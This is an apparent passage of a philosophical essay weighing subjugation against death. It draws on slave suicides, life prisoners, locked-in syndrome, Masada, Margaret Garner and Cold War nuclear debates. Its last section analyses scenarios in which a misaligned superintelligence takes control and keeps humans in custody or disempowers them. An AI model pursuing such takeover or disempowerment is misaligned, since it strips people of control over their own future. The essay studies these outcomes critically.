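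Some evidence suggests that knowing freedom made bondage harder to bear. *Race, Mental Illness, and the Civil War Era* quotes Sommerville as writing that slaves who had "tasted freedom" seem to have been the most prone to suicidal thoughts. The National Humanities Center's *Suicide among Slaves* reprints an 1843 newspaper story about George, a skilled mechanic in Georgia whose owners freed him in their will. Their heirs overturned the will and took him away by steamboat, and he ended his life on the journey. The newspaper described this as preferring death to slavery. George was well placed to judge, but he had just suffered a shocking betrayal, and he did not live to find out whether his feelings would have changed.

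In November 1815, after a sale that separated her from her family, Ann Williams was waiting in a Washington tavern for traders to take her to Georgia. She was badly injured there in what an abolitionist writer described as an attempt to kill herself. Some historians assumed that she had died, but she survived and sued for her freedom in 1828. Early Washington DC's *Ann Williams v. George Miller & George Miller Jr* reports that on 2 July 1832 a jury found for her and three of her children. She never again saw the two children whom traders had already sold. The court records cast doubt on whether she had wanted to die in 1815, but if she had, she was wrong to think that she had no prospect of freedom.

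### Beccaria and Mill on life imprisonment

Cesare Beccaria, an Italian reformer, argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that states should replace execution with penal servitude for life. He thought lasting punishments make a deeper impression than intense ones, because people soon forget an execution but are reminded of the penalty for crime whenever they see a man labouring in chains for life. He also thought that many criminals face death calmly, out of religious zeal, vanity or a wish to end their misery, but that zeal and vanity soon fade once a man is in chains.

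Beccaria recommended penal servitude because he thought it looks worse to spectators than it is for the convict. He considered the objection that it is as cruel as death, and conceded that the convict's unhappy moments added together might be even worse. But he replied that they are spread over a lifetime, so the convict does not feel them all at once. A spectator imagines the whole sum, while the convict is absorbed in the present and finds "resources and consolations" that spectators know nothing about.

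In a speech to the House of Commons on 21 April 1868, John Stuart Mill opposed a proposal to abolish the death penalty, arguing that execution was a less cruel punishment for the worst murders than life imprisonment. He contrasted "the short pang of a rapid death" with shutting a man in a "living tomb", where he would do hard, monotonous work for what might be a long life, with no pleasures and almost no hope. Mill thought that death frightens people more, relative to its real severity, than any other punishment.

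Mill and Beccaria both wanted a punishment that would deter people while hurting the criminal as little as possible, but they disagreed about whether people overestimate the severity of death or of life imprisonment. Mill's comparison counts the pain of dying but leaves out the future that death takes away, which is a much larger loss for someone whose future would be good. His comparison therefore works only if the years in prison would contain more bad than good. Beccaria's reply is also incomplete, because spreading pain over thirty years does not reduce the total. But if prisoners find consolations that outsiders cannot see, the total may be smaller than it looks, and Mill had no evidence that prisoners lack such consolations. Kant was sure that a man of honour would choose death over convict labour, but he also had no evidence about what prisoners choose.

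### Prisoners who ask to die

In 2007, 310 Italian prisoners serving life sentences signed a letter asking President Giorgio Napolitano to have them executed instead. Carmelo Musumeci, a gangster who had been in prison for about seventeen years, wrote the letter, and the newspaper *La Repubblica* published it. He said the prisoners were tired of dying a little every day and would rather die just once. Italy had almost 1,300 life prisoners, so nearly a quarter of them signed.

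The signatories knew that the president could not grant their request, because Italy had long since abolished the death penalty. Signing carried no risk of execution and drew attention to their campaign against life sentences. Some may have meant the request, but the letter doesn't show how many would have accepted execution if the state had offered it. They were also protesting the lack of hope of release. Most Italian lifers could apply for release after 26 years, but the law excluded many people convicted of Mafia crimes unless they cooperated with prosecutors. Musumeci eventually won conditional release.

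In the United States, prisoners sentenced to death can bring about their own execution by giving up their appeals. Lawyers call those who do this volunteers. Gary Gilmore, who had refused to appeal, was the first person executed after the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume. Utah put him to death in January 1977. Blume (2005), in *Killing the Willing*, counted 106 volunteers among the 885 people executed from then through 2003, or 12 percent.

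Even 12 percent is too high a measure of how common the choice is, because volunteers die sooner than prisoners who appeal, and many who appeal successfully are never executed. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 7,000 people who were under sentence of death at some point between 1977 and 2003. The 106 volunteers were about 1.5 percent of them.

Blume also found that nearly 88 percent of the volunteers had a history of mental illness or substance abuse. A court must find a prisoner competent before he can waive his appeals, but a competent person can still be severely depressed. Many volunteers were also in solitary confinement and expected the state to execute them eventually. They were choosing between an early death and a later one after years of isolation, rather than between death and an ordinary life sentence. Some may have thought they deserved to die.

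Not everyone who fights execution wants to spend their life in prison. Many hope that a court will free them, and appeals often go ahead unless the prisoner acts to stop them. In December 2024 President Joe Biden reduced the sentences of 37 federal prisoners from death to life imprisonment without parole. Two of them, Shannon Agofsky and Len Davis, asked a court to block the change. They said they were innocent and feared that courts would examine their appeals less closely if they no longer faced execution. They were accepting a greater risk of death for a better chance of freedom, as Douglass and his friends did when they planned their escape, so their request doesn't show that they preferred death to life in prison.

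### Predicting a life and living it

Doctors have found something among patients that resembles Beccaria's claim that spectators overlook a prisoner's consolations. *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses* (Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, 2016) reports a survey in which 180 hospital patients aged 60 or over, with conditions such as advanced cancer or heart failure, compared various states with death. About two-thirds said that being unable to get out of bed would be as bad as death or worse, and similar shares said this about needing a breathing machine or being incontinent. Far fewer said it about using a wheelchair.

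These patients knew more about illness than most people, but the majority were predicting how they would feel in a state they had never experienced. People with locked-in syndrome live in a state that many of us would expect to find unbearable. They are conscious and can think clearly but are almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes.

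Bruno and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Ninety-one (54 percent) replied, and 65 gave usable information about their quality of life. Each rated their present well-being on a scale from the worst period of their life before the illness to the best. Forty-seven of them said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Those who had been locked in longer were more likely to say they were happy.

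The 47 were 72 percent of the people in the analysis but only 28 percent of those who received the questionnaire. The happiest people may have been the most willing to answer, and anyone who had died or had never joined the association could not take part. Carers had to help with the answers, which may have made some people reluctant to complain. The link with time is also uncertain, because the most miserable may have died earlier. Even so, at least 47 people were living happily in a condition that many of the hospital patients would probably have considered as bad as death.

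People who were happy did not always want to live as long as possible. More than half of those who answered a question about resuscitation did not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, though only 7 percent wanted euthanasia.

People probably predict badly how they will feel after a loss because they think about the moment it happens and forget how much else will occupy them later. Prisoners seem to adapt too. The psychologists Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino, who followed Canadian inmates in the 1980s, found that distress was worst at the start of a sentence and then eased. Suicides likewise appear in the records of slavery most often just after capture and arrival.

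Adaptation can also hide harm. Douglass thought that masters made slaves contented by keeping them from thinking, and a person who has stopped hoping for much may report being happy with very little. When people with locked-in syndrome report being happy, their reports are harder to dismiss this way, because they remember moving and speaking and know what they have lost. If their reports are sincere, a person can lose nearly all physical independence and still find their life good.

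### What choosing to live can show

Brown argued that slaves who killed themselves proved that life without liberty was worthless. Far more slaves did not kill themselves, but this does not prove the opposite, because people can go on living for reasons unrelated to how good they expect their lives to be.

Solomon Northup, a free man from New York whom kidnappers sold into slavery, wrote in *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853) that in many unhappy hours he had found it pleasant to think of death as a rest. The thought vanished when he had to fight a white overseer for his life. Life was dear to him, he said, "enslaved and treated as I was". He added that even a worm will struggle to live, so he seems to have attributed his reaction to instinct rather than a judgement about his future.

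In August 1850 a convention of opponents of slavery in Cazenovia, New York, sent a public letter to American slaves. The convention claimed that many thousands of slaves had already killed themselves and urged the rest not to despair. "Live to escape from slavery!" it wrote, and it told them to live to serve God until he called them. A slave who took this advice might have done so out of hope or faith. Someone who believed that suicide was a sin God would punish after death could think their life on earth worse than nothing and still be afraid to end it. Others had children or parents who depended on them, and guards or crews often prevented captives from dying.

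Because of these obstacles, a person's decision to go on living doesn't show that he expects his future to be better for him than death. Suppose that a future above zero is better for him than death, and that fear, faith and duty together count for as much in his decision as 30 units of well-being. He will then go on living unless he expects his future to be worse than −30. If he does go on living, we can infer that he expects a future above −30, but not whether he expects one above zero.

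A decision to die is also uncertain evidence. Depression can make a future worth 20 seem worth −40, which would be enough to overcome the same obstacles. That person would choose death, while someone who correctly judged their future to be worth −20 would stay alive. We therefore can't infer how many lives were worth living from how many people chose to die. People's accounts of their lives can be better evidence, especially if they give them calmly and over a long period, but few slaves or prisoners have had the chance to speak freely.

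It would be even harder to learn from any of these people how bad it is merely to have a master, because none of the studies covers a contented servant. Most slaves also suffered violence, hunger or separation from their families. Life prisoners face constant interference from guards, and solitary confinement can do them serious harm even where courts limit what the guards may do. People with locked-in syndrome depend on others for everything, but no one owns them, and the law protects them from their carers.

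## Whether anyone can judge that others are better off dead

Someone who chooses between death and subjugation for other people may not know what those people care about, as they would if choosing only for themselves. At Masada in the first century and in Ohio in 1856, people killed members of their own families to spare them from slavery. During the Cold War, philosophers argued over whether whole nations should risk death to avoid Soviet rule.

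### Masada

In *The Jewish War*, the Jewish historian Josephus describes the Roman siege of Masada, a fortress above the Dead Sea where rebels were holding out with their families. The siege took place in 73 or 74, a few years after Rome destroyed Jerusalem. When the Romans broke through the wall, the rebels' leader, Eleazar, urged the men to kill their wives and children and then die themselves. Josephus reports that 960 people died, and that two women and five children survived by hiding.

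Josephus's Eleazar gives several reasons for the killings. He says that the rebels resolved long ago to serve nobody but God, and that God has now condemned them. He wants the wives to die before soldiers can abuse them, and the children before they know slavery. He also tells the men to leave the food stores untouched, so the Romans will see that hunger did not drive the rebels to kill themselves. Only what he says about the wives and children concerns their own good.

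Some of the men hesitate out of pity for their families, so Eleazar speaks again. He describes how the Romans torture captives and says death sets the soul free. If he is right about the soul, death might be good even for someone with a happy life ahead, and whether death is better than slavery no longer depends on how bad slavery is.

These speeches are an unreliable record of what anyone said. Josephus was not there. He says that one of the women who hid told the Romans what had happened, but ancient historians often composed speeches for their characters, and the second speech echoes Plato. Archaeologists who dug at Masada in the 1960s found the remains of fewer than thirty people, and nobody knows whether they were rebels. The historian Shaye Cohen argued in 1982 that some of the rebels probably did kill their families and themselves, but that others fought or hid, and that Josephus turned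 this confusion into a single unanimous act.

Josephus had faced the same choice. Six or seven years earlier, as a rebel commander, he hid in a cave with about forty others, who wanted to die rather than surrender. By his own account, he told them that it is noble to die for liberty in battle, at the enemy's hands, but not at one's own. They went ahead anyway. He was one of the last two left alive, and he surrendered. He later lived in Rome on a pension from the emperor. So Josephus, who wrote the best-known speech for preferring death to Roman rule, had chosen to live under it himself, though as a favoured client and not as a slave.

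If Eleazar did say something like this, he could make a good guess about the near future. According to Josephus, after Jerusalem fell the Romans sent many of their adult prisoners to forced labour or the arena and sold those under seventeen. The men probably had little to lose by dying. The children faced slavery, perhaps for decades, but Eleazar could not know what kind of slavery it would be, which of them would suffer most, or which might one day be freed, as some Roman slaves were.

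In Josephus's story, nobody asks the wives whether they want to die, though they could have answered. The two women who hid, one of them a relative of Eleazar, evidently wanted to live. By deciding for their wives, the men used the same absolute power that they refused to let the Romans have over them.

### Margaret Garner

In January 1856 Margaret Garner, an enslaved woman of about twenty-two, crossed the frozen Ohio River from Kentucky to the free state of Ohio with her husband, his parents and her four children. Within hours, slave catchers and federal marshals surrounded the house where the family was hiding. Before they could seize her, Garner killed her two-year-old daughter, Mary, and tried to kill the other children.

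A minister who visited Garner in jail asked whether she had been almost mad at the time. He reported that she said she had been quite calm, and that she would rather end her children's suffering at once than let slavery kill them bit by bit. Lucy Stone, an antislavery campaigner who also talked to her, told the courtroom that the children's pale faces showed what enslaved women had to endure, and that Garner had wanted to save her daughter from it. Both opposed slavery, so some of the words they reported may be their own. But both described Garner's decision as a mother's judgement about how her child's life would go, not as a matter of honour.

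Garner knew far more about slavery than Eleazar did, because she had lived it. She also had reason to expect that recapture would make things worse, and it did. A federal commissioner sent the family back to Kentucky, and her owner soon put them on a steamboat to the Deep South. The boat was in a collision, and Garner's baby daughter drowned.

Garner could not foresee the Civil War, or that slavery would end in 1865, when Mary would have been about twelve. Suppose Mary would have lived another fifty years, each worth −1 to her in slavery and 1 in freedom, though freedom for Black people in the South still meant poverty and violence. A lifetime in slavery would be worth −50, and ten years of slavery followed by forty of freedom would be worth 30. On these figures, Mary's prospects were better than death only if her chance of freedom within ten years was above about 62%, and hardly anyone in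 1856 would have put it so high. Garner's judgement may have been reasonable given what she knew, even if it was wrong about the life Mary would have had.

The figure of −1 is also a guess about another person. Garner knew how slavery felt to her, but not how it would feel to Mary, or what friends and children Mary might have had. Parents and doctors sometimes have to judge whether a dying infant's life has become too painful to prolong, so such a judgement can sometimes be made for someone who can't speak. But Mary, unlike such an infant, would have been able to make the judgement herself in a few years.

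Garner died of typhoid in 1858. Her husband, Robert, told a newspaper in 1870 that before she died she had urged him to live in hope of freedom. If he remembered correctly, she didn't think every slave would be better off dead. Whatever one thinks of what she did, most of the blame for Mary's death belongs to the people trying to take the family back into slavery.

### Jaspers and Hook on total rule

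By the late 1950s both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and some people in the West said it was better to be dead than red. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers came closer than most serious writers to agreeing with them. He had lived under the Nazis, who had planned to send him and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), he describes nuclear war and totalitarian rule as equal threats. "By one, we lose life," he writes, and "by the other, a life that is worth living" (quoted in Time's *Books*, 1961).

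Jaspers rejected the idea that people should submit to totalitarian rule to avoid nuclear war. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, quotes his statement that individual life "as well as all life" can be "staked and sacrificed" for a life worth living. Bousquet explains that Jaspers thought people without freedom could not live authentically and would merely persist as biological creatures. Jaspers also wrote that man either grows in freedom or "forfeits his right to live". This is a claim about what people deserve rather than about their well-being, as is Kant's remark that a person should preserve his life only so far as he is worthy to live. Someone can be unworthy of a life that is good for him.

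Jaspers also did not think the choice was certain to be so stark. According to Time, he argued that one atom bomb would not necessarily lead to all the others, and that people under totalitarian rule might eventually recover their freedom. If he was right about recovery, it is hard to see why he gave the two dangers equal weight, since extinction is permanent and totalitarian rule might not be.

Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, was the best-known defender of nuclear resistance. Russell recalls in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Hook's own essay in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a *Partisan Review* symposium, is more cautious. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear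 weapons. He called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender, and he thought it dogmatic to predict that a war would destroy all life. In that essay he was accepting a risk he believed to be small, which does not require preferring extinction to Soviet rule.

Hook also imagined those who died resisting Hitler asking why anyone had expected them to die fighting evils that others now found "perfectly tolerable to live under". A possible answer is that they died to free others, as Cicero had offered to do. It would be hard to explain whom they were trying to rescue if they had thought that everyone living under Hitler would be better off dead.

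Hook's case was partly about honour. He objected to people who would give up any moral principle to survive, and he thought the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto had died more nobly than those who went to their deaths without resisting. *Sidney Hook*, a retrospective on his career, includes his remark that survival is "not the be-all and end-all of a life worthy of man". One can agree with this and still think most people living under a dictator have lives worth living.

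### Russell and Kenny against them

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons in his old age, argues in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) that Patrick Henry's slogan made sense in 1775 because Henry's death might have helped his cause, but that a nuclear war could not produce the liberty Henry wanted. Russell notes that even Herman Kahn, an American strategist who thought such a war could sometimes be justified, expected it to lead at best to "disaster socialism". The survivors would have lost their freedom as well as most of their fellow citizens.

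Hook thought it "monstrous" to suppose that we cannot call an action right or wrong unless we are certain that someone will survive it. In *The Cold War and the West*, he draws a comparison with a sinking ship, where people still ought not to behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats. He is right about that, but the comparison does not answer Russell's objection that the deaths would achieve nothing for liberty.

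Russell also appealed to hope. He wrote that there have been many dreadful tyrannies, and that in time people have reformed them or swept them away. In his autobiography he says he reminded Hook that Genghis Khan ruled horribly and Kublai Khan, about a generation later, ruled admirably. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of contrary examples, and that his own reply was "not a logical argument".

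Russell's argument is stronger than he acknowledged. He needed to show only that the chance of a tyranny improving was large enough, not that it would probably improve. The same reasoning applies to a single captive's hope of release.

Hook had a serious reason to think the chance would be small. A Communist world government with the only nuclear weapons could order any town to hand over its resistance fighters or face immediate destruction. The townspeople would have the same reason to give in as their governments had. Communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989 and in the Soviet Union in 1991, which fits Russell's view of tyrannies. But those governments had free and richer rivals, so their collapse is weaker evidence about a tyranny that ruled the whole world.

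Russell's strongest objection is that a nuclear war would kill many people in India and Africa who "wish only to be let alone". Even if every American would rather die than live under Communism, Americans would have no right to make that choice for Indians. Nobody proposed to ask people in neutral countries for their own views, just as nobody asked the wives at Masada.

In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the English philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it depends on a willingness to kill huge numbers of innocent people. Someone who would rather die than live under Soviet rule may have a reason to risk his own life, but that preference gives him no reason to kill the citizens of Moscow, who were already living under Soviet rule and mostly wanted to go on living.

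Russell had earlier held the opposite view. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, quotes an article of October 1945 in which Russell preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world rule by a government as evil as the Nazis'. For about three years he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He believed that only one side would have the bomb and that the war might be short.

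Russell's two positions are consistent, because a war in 1948 would not have ended the human race. But Russell, one of the cleverest men in Europe, was badly wrong about the facts. Lackey reports that the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and at most fifty in 1948, too few to defeat the Soviet army. A war would probably have killed great numbers of Russian civilians and left Western Europe under Soviet occupation, the kind of outcome Russell wanted to prevent. Anyone who weighs millions of other people's lives against their freedom needs to get such facts right.

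### Accepting a risk of war

People who agree that domination is better than death can still disagree about nuclear weapons. The table below uses the earlier values of 100 for a free future, 20 for a subjugated one and 0 for death, with two invented sets of probabilities. The last column gives the average value of a person's prospects.

| Policy | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of domination | Value |
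|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, if war is unlikely | 2% | 3% | 95.6 |
| Disarmament, if it invites conquest | 1% | 30% | 75 |
| Deterrence, if war is likely | 20% | 5% | 76 |
| Disarmament, if conquest is hard | 5% | 20% | 79 |

Deterrence is much better on the first set of figures, which are close to what Hook believed, but slightly worse than disarmament on the second. McMahan defended something like the second set in 1986. He argued that if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on conventional forces, the chance of war would fall, and the chance of Soviet domination would not rise by significantly more than that. McMahan also discusses the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who supported deterrence because he wanted to minimise the total chance of disaster. Kavka accepted that deterrence carried a greater risk of nuclear war than disarmament did, even though he considered nuclear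 war the worse of the two disasters.

Some of Hook's fellow contributors also thought the slogans missed the point. One rejected both "better red than dead" and "better dead than red" while other courses of action remained. Another wrote in *The Cold War and the West* that the real problem was how to balance the risk of nuclear war against the risk of Communist expansion.

A supporter of deterrence might say that if each of us would risk death to defend our country, all of us should be willing to risk nuclear destruction. McMahan replies that each person may be willing to die only if they assume others will survive. A soldier who risks his life for his children's freedom has not agreed to a policy that also risks his children's lives.

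McMahan thinks the main reason to fear nuclear war more than domination is that war might end the human race. He considers it far more important that future people exist than that they live free of Soviet rule. He is right only if it matters that new people come into existence, which philosophers dispute. People who never exist are not deprived of anything, so his argument about them cannot show whether domination is worse than death for someone already alive.

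### McMahan's asymmetry

McMahan has another argument, which applies only to people who are already alive. It starts from the claim that domination would be worse than destruction because liberty matters so much, and it has five steps:

1. Most people living under Soviet domination seem to find their lives worth living, and most people in the West probably would too. For them, dying in a nuclear war would be worse than domination.
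2. Suppose that many people would nevertheless prefer death to domination.
3. If a war kills everyone, it also kills those who would have preferred to live under domination, and they can never get what they wanted.
4. If everyone survives under domination, those who prefer death can still choose it.
5. Survival therefore leaves the decision to each person, and destruction does not. Someone who cares about liberty should regard destruction as worse.

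The argument does not depend on who is right about the value of life under a dictator. Hook and a shopkeeper in Warsaw could disagree and each be right about their own life. If both survive, each can act on their own judgement, but if both die, Hook's judgement has decided the matter for the shopkeeper too.

The same reasoning counts against Eleazar's decision for the women at Masada, and to some extent against Garner's for her daughter Mary. A woman the Romans captured might have come to wish she had died, but she would have reached that view herself. Mary could have grown up and decided what her life was worth.

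To see how much the argument depends on people being able to end their lives, suppose 100 people face domination. Some would value life under it at 20 and want to live, and the others would value it at −20 and want to die. The table shows the total value for all 100 people, compared with 0 if everyone dies.

| Who wants what | Exit has no cost | Exit costs 5 each | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 want to live, 10 to die | 1,800 | 1,750 | 1,600 |
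| 10 want to live, 90 to die | 200 | −250 | −1,600 |

When most people want to live, survival is better than destruction in every column. When most want to die, survival is better only if those who want to die can do so without much hardship. Even when most want to die, nobody would be entitled to kill the ten who want to live in order to spare the ninety. A negative total means that the ninety would lose more by surviving than the ten would gain, which does not establish that the ten have agreed to die.

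### What the asymmetry assumes

McMahan's fourth step assumes that people under domination can still end their lives. The Stoics assumed this too when they said that the door is always open, but crews and guards prevented many captives from dying. Small children and severely disabled people may be unable to act on a wish to die. A regime might watch its prisoners constantly, and a superintelligence might be able to watch everyone. If people cannot end their lives, domination forces some of them to live against their will, just as destruction forces others to die. The argument from liberty no longer clearly favours survival, and we have to ask how many people are in each group and how much is at stake for them.

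The argument also assumes that people's preferences are informed. People who have lived under domination know more about it than people who only imagine it, just as people with locked-in syndrome know more about that condition than healthy people do. But a dictator can control what his subjects learn and teach their children not to want freedom. A defender of "better dead than red" could say that such people choose to live only because they do not know what they have lost.

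Some subjugated people who say that they want to live may not understand their own good. But acting on that judgment would mean killing them against their stated wishes. Masters and dictators have long claimed to know better than their subjects what was good for them. Anyone who opposes domination should be very reluctant to justify a killing with the same claim, which the victim could no longer dispute.

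The third assumption is that choosing death is not itself a grave harm, but for most people it would be. Faith or a sense of duty could stop a person from escaping domination through death, even if nobody was guarding her. If a father chose to die, his children would lose him and still live under the dictator. People would also have to endure domination to learn whether they could bear it, and some would choose death in a despair that would have passed, as Douglass's did.

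Because of these burdens, domination can be worse than a quick death for some people even when exit is possible, so McMahan was right to say only that it "need not be worse" for them. But the burdens do not give those people, or anyone acting on their behalf, a reason to choose death for everyone else.

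## Surviving under a misaligned superintelligence

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, as saying that if computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Minsky was describing custody, in which humans survive at the discretion of a superintelligence they cannot control or remove. McMahan was thinking of human rulers, who grow old and can lose power, when he argued that domination need not be worse than destruction. A superintelligence might not age or lose power, and it might be able to stop people from escaping even by dying.

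### Even a friendly master

Sparrow starts from Minsky's remark. Many researchers hope to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it cares about human welfare, but he argues that humans would be its slaves even if they succeeded. By Pettit's definition, we would be slaves because the AI could interfere with us at will, even if it didn't want to. Similarly, a kind owner may let a pet roam the house but can stop it at any time.

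Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might leave people free. It might interfere only when this is good for them, but a benevolent dictator does the same. It might ask people what they want and then do it. He replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only because citizens can overthrow it as a last resort, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. The hardest case for him is an AI that is certain never to want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks we would still be at the AI's mercy, since it could harm us if it wanted to.

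Republican theorists normally propose reforming a dominating institution by limiting its powers or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that there is nothing to reform if the domination comes from the gap in ability. People can contest a central bank's decisions because they understand roughly what it does and can override it, but they could neither understand nor override a mind far beyond their own.

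In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same premises would make God's existence undesirable. Luck means a minimal God, who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI and might never intervene in the world. Such a God could still interfere whenever he chose, and nobody could overthrow him or deal with him as an equal. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, must reject one of the premises.

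Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. Suppose that new technology makes humanity so decadent that it decides to attack every civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. An AI could prevent this only if it were able to act against our interests. Parents also have power over their children that nobody fully checks, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as possible while someone can still step in for the right reasons.

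This gives little reassurance about a misaligned superintelligence, because it has no reliable tendency to act for the right reasons. The decadence example also shows only that dominating us might be good for the aliens we would otherwise attack, not that it would be good for us.

Billions of people believe that they live under a God whose power they cannot check or escape, even by dying, yet few of them conclude that they would be better off without another day of life. A republican can answer that believers trust God to be good, while survivors would have no such reason to trust a misaligned AI. That is true, but it means that well-being depends largely on how the master is likely to behave, rather than on unchecked power by itself.

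Neither philosopher ranks life as a pet below death. Sparrow says that superintelligence would be "disastrous for humanity" and that its benefits would have to be spectacular to justify giving up our freedom. He is comparing life as a pet with a free future. If a free future is worth 100, life as a pet 20 and death 0, life as a pet is a disaster because people lose four-fifths of what they could have had, but it is still better than death. Near the end of his article, he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet.

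Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence "may well be very bad", but denies that the loss of freedom would make it bad, provided the AI was the right kind of agent. Luck also compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. If the worst that can happen is a crash and the best is a hijacking that everyone survives, nobody should board. But a passenger already on the plane would much rather be hijacked than crash. The analogy depends on the hijacking ending after a few days, and a superintelligence might keep people in custody for longer.

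### Prosperous and powerless

Being an AI's pet is one of several ways people might survive but lose power. According to Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, AI systems would dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them by taking away their ability to build good lives, and disenfranchise humanity by deciding the direction of civilisation in place of humans.

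Humanity could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. Humanity has no say in most of what happens, but people on Earth could have lives as good as any today. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be.

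A misaligned superintelligence that always wanted more resources would have reason to take the ones people need to live. Bales suggests that it might still leave people a comfortable life, either because it cares slightly about human flourishing or because humans have weapons destructive enough to make seizing the Earth too risky. Comfortable custody is therefore only one possible outcome of losing control, and it may not be the most likely.

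*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Humans might remain numerous and prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the future, with no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a disaster if people handed over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) groups lost control over the future, lost capacity for flourishing lives and extinction under the term "AGI takeover catastrophe".

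An existential catastrophe is one that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes irreversible loss of control as closing off futures in which humanity could realise its highest ideals. Both descriptions concern what humanity as a whole could have become, so we cannot infer from them whether a particular survivor has a life worth living.

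Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of the world by whether humans survive, what their civilisation can do and how much influence they have. None of these measures how well anyone's life goes. Suppose ten billion people live in custody, with futures worth 40 units each, but humanity could otherwise have lasted a million years in freedom. The loss to humanity might be enormous even though all ten billion have good reason to want to live. Conversely, a terrible war that humanity recovers from is not an existential catastrophe, but some people caught in it may have had futures worse than death.

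Some writers expect disempowered people to live much less comfortably. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a state that relies on AI for most of its work and government and comes to treat its citizens as threats or inconveniences. Citizens might need an AI's help to understand the laws, and might struggle to keep "basic autonomy and dignity". They would face constant interference and probably a good deal of distress.

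In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in our best interests and decides better than we can. Humanity would effectively be under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot. People could submit, or insist on deciding for themselves and do worse. Krook assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy, and defends this by discussing the "happy slave". Slave owners claimed their slaves were content, and visitors took the slaves' singing as proof, but Frederick Douglass explained that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

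Douglass was correcting people who had misread the songs. He remembered his friends at Freeland's farm and his Sunday school with great pleasure, and he did not think slaves were never happy. Even if Krook's assumption is true, it gives us a strong reason not to enter the conservatorship but does not imply that people already living under one would be better off dead. The same is true of Rousseau's similar claim about liberty.

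Some people would welcome being looked after. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of us all the time. Someone who really wants this would presumably lose less in custody than someone who hates having a master.

### Three kinds of custody

How custody compares with death depends on what the custody is like. In each version below, people are healthy, safe and comfortable, and have friends and families.

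- **Rarely interfered with:** People choose their own work, partners and pastimes. The AI steps in only if they try to build something that could threaten it.
- **Closely managed:** The AI decides where people live, what work they do and how they spend most of their time. It does this gently and without causing pain.
- **No exit:** The AI rarely interferes, but it keeps everyone alive whether or not they want to go on living. In the other two versions, people may refuse treatment that would prolong their lives.

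The table shows how each version would compare with death for the person living it, under each of the main positions. The "strong view" is that subjugation alone makes any life worse than death.

| Position | Rarely interfered with | Closely managed | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero and the strong view | Worse | Worse | Worse, and more so the longer it lasts |
| Seneca's letters | Death preferable, mainly for honour | Death preferable, mainly for honour | Death preferable but unavailable |
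| Strict Stoic theory | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |
| Pettit's republicanism | Unfree, but probably better | Unfree; depends on which other goods remain | Unfree; depends on which other goods remain |
| Douglass | Worse if "hopeless bondage" | Worse if "hopeless bondage" | Worse if "hopeless bondage" |
| Kant | No ranking by well-being; a duty to live on | No ranking by well-being; a duty to live on | The same, since nobody had a right to leave |
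| Hobbes and Locke | Better | Better unless life becomes a misery | The same, but misery might have no end |
| Hedonists | Better | Better if still pleasant overall | Better if pleasant overall |
| Desire theorists | Better for most people | Worse for anyone who hates it enough | Worse for those who want to leave badly enough |
| Objective list theorists | Depends how great an evil domination is | More likely to be worse | Depends how great an evil being trapped is |

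It is hard to know what Douglass would have thought of the first version. He preferred death to hopeless bondage, and custody might well be hopeless. But under Freeland, his best master, he objected mainly that the powers of his body and soul belonged to another man. An AI that rarely interfered would not use anyone's powers. He might still have hated living under it, but he could have run his Sunday school openly.

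Close management would take away much more. Suppose that only some of the 40 units of comfort, health and friendship in the woman's future depend on freedom. If the AI rarely interferes, she might lose 10 units because she cannot fully rely on what she has. If it also chooses her work and plans her days, she might lose another 25 because her achievements are no longer really hers, which would leave her with 5. Her future would fall below zero only if she found the management itself unpleasant, or if it were bad for her regardless of how she felt.

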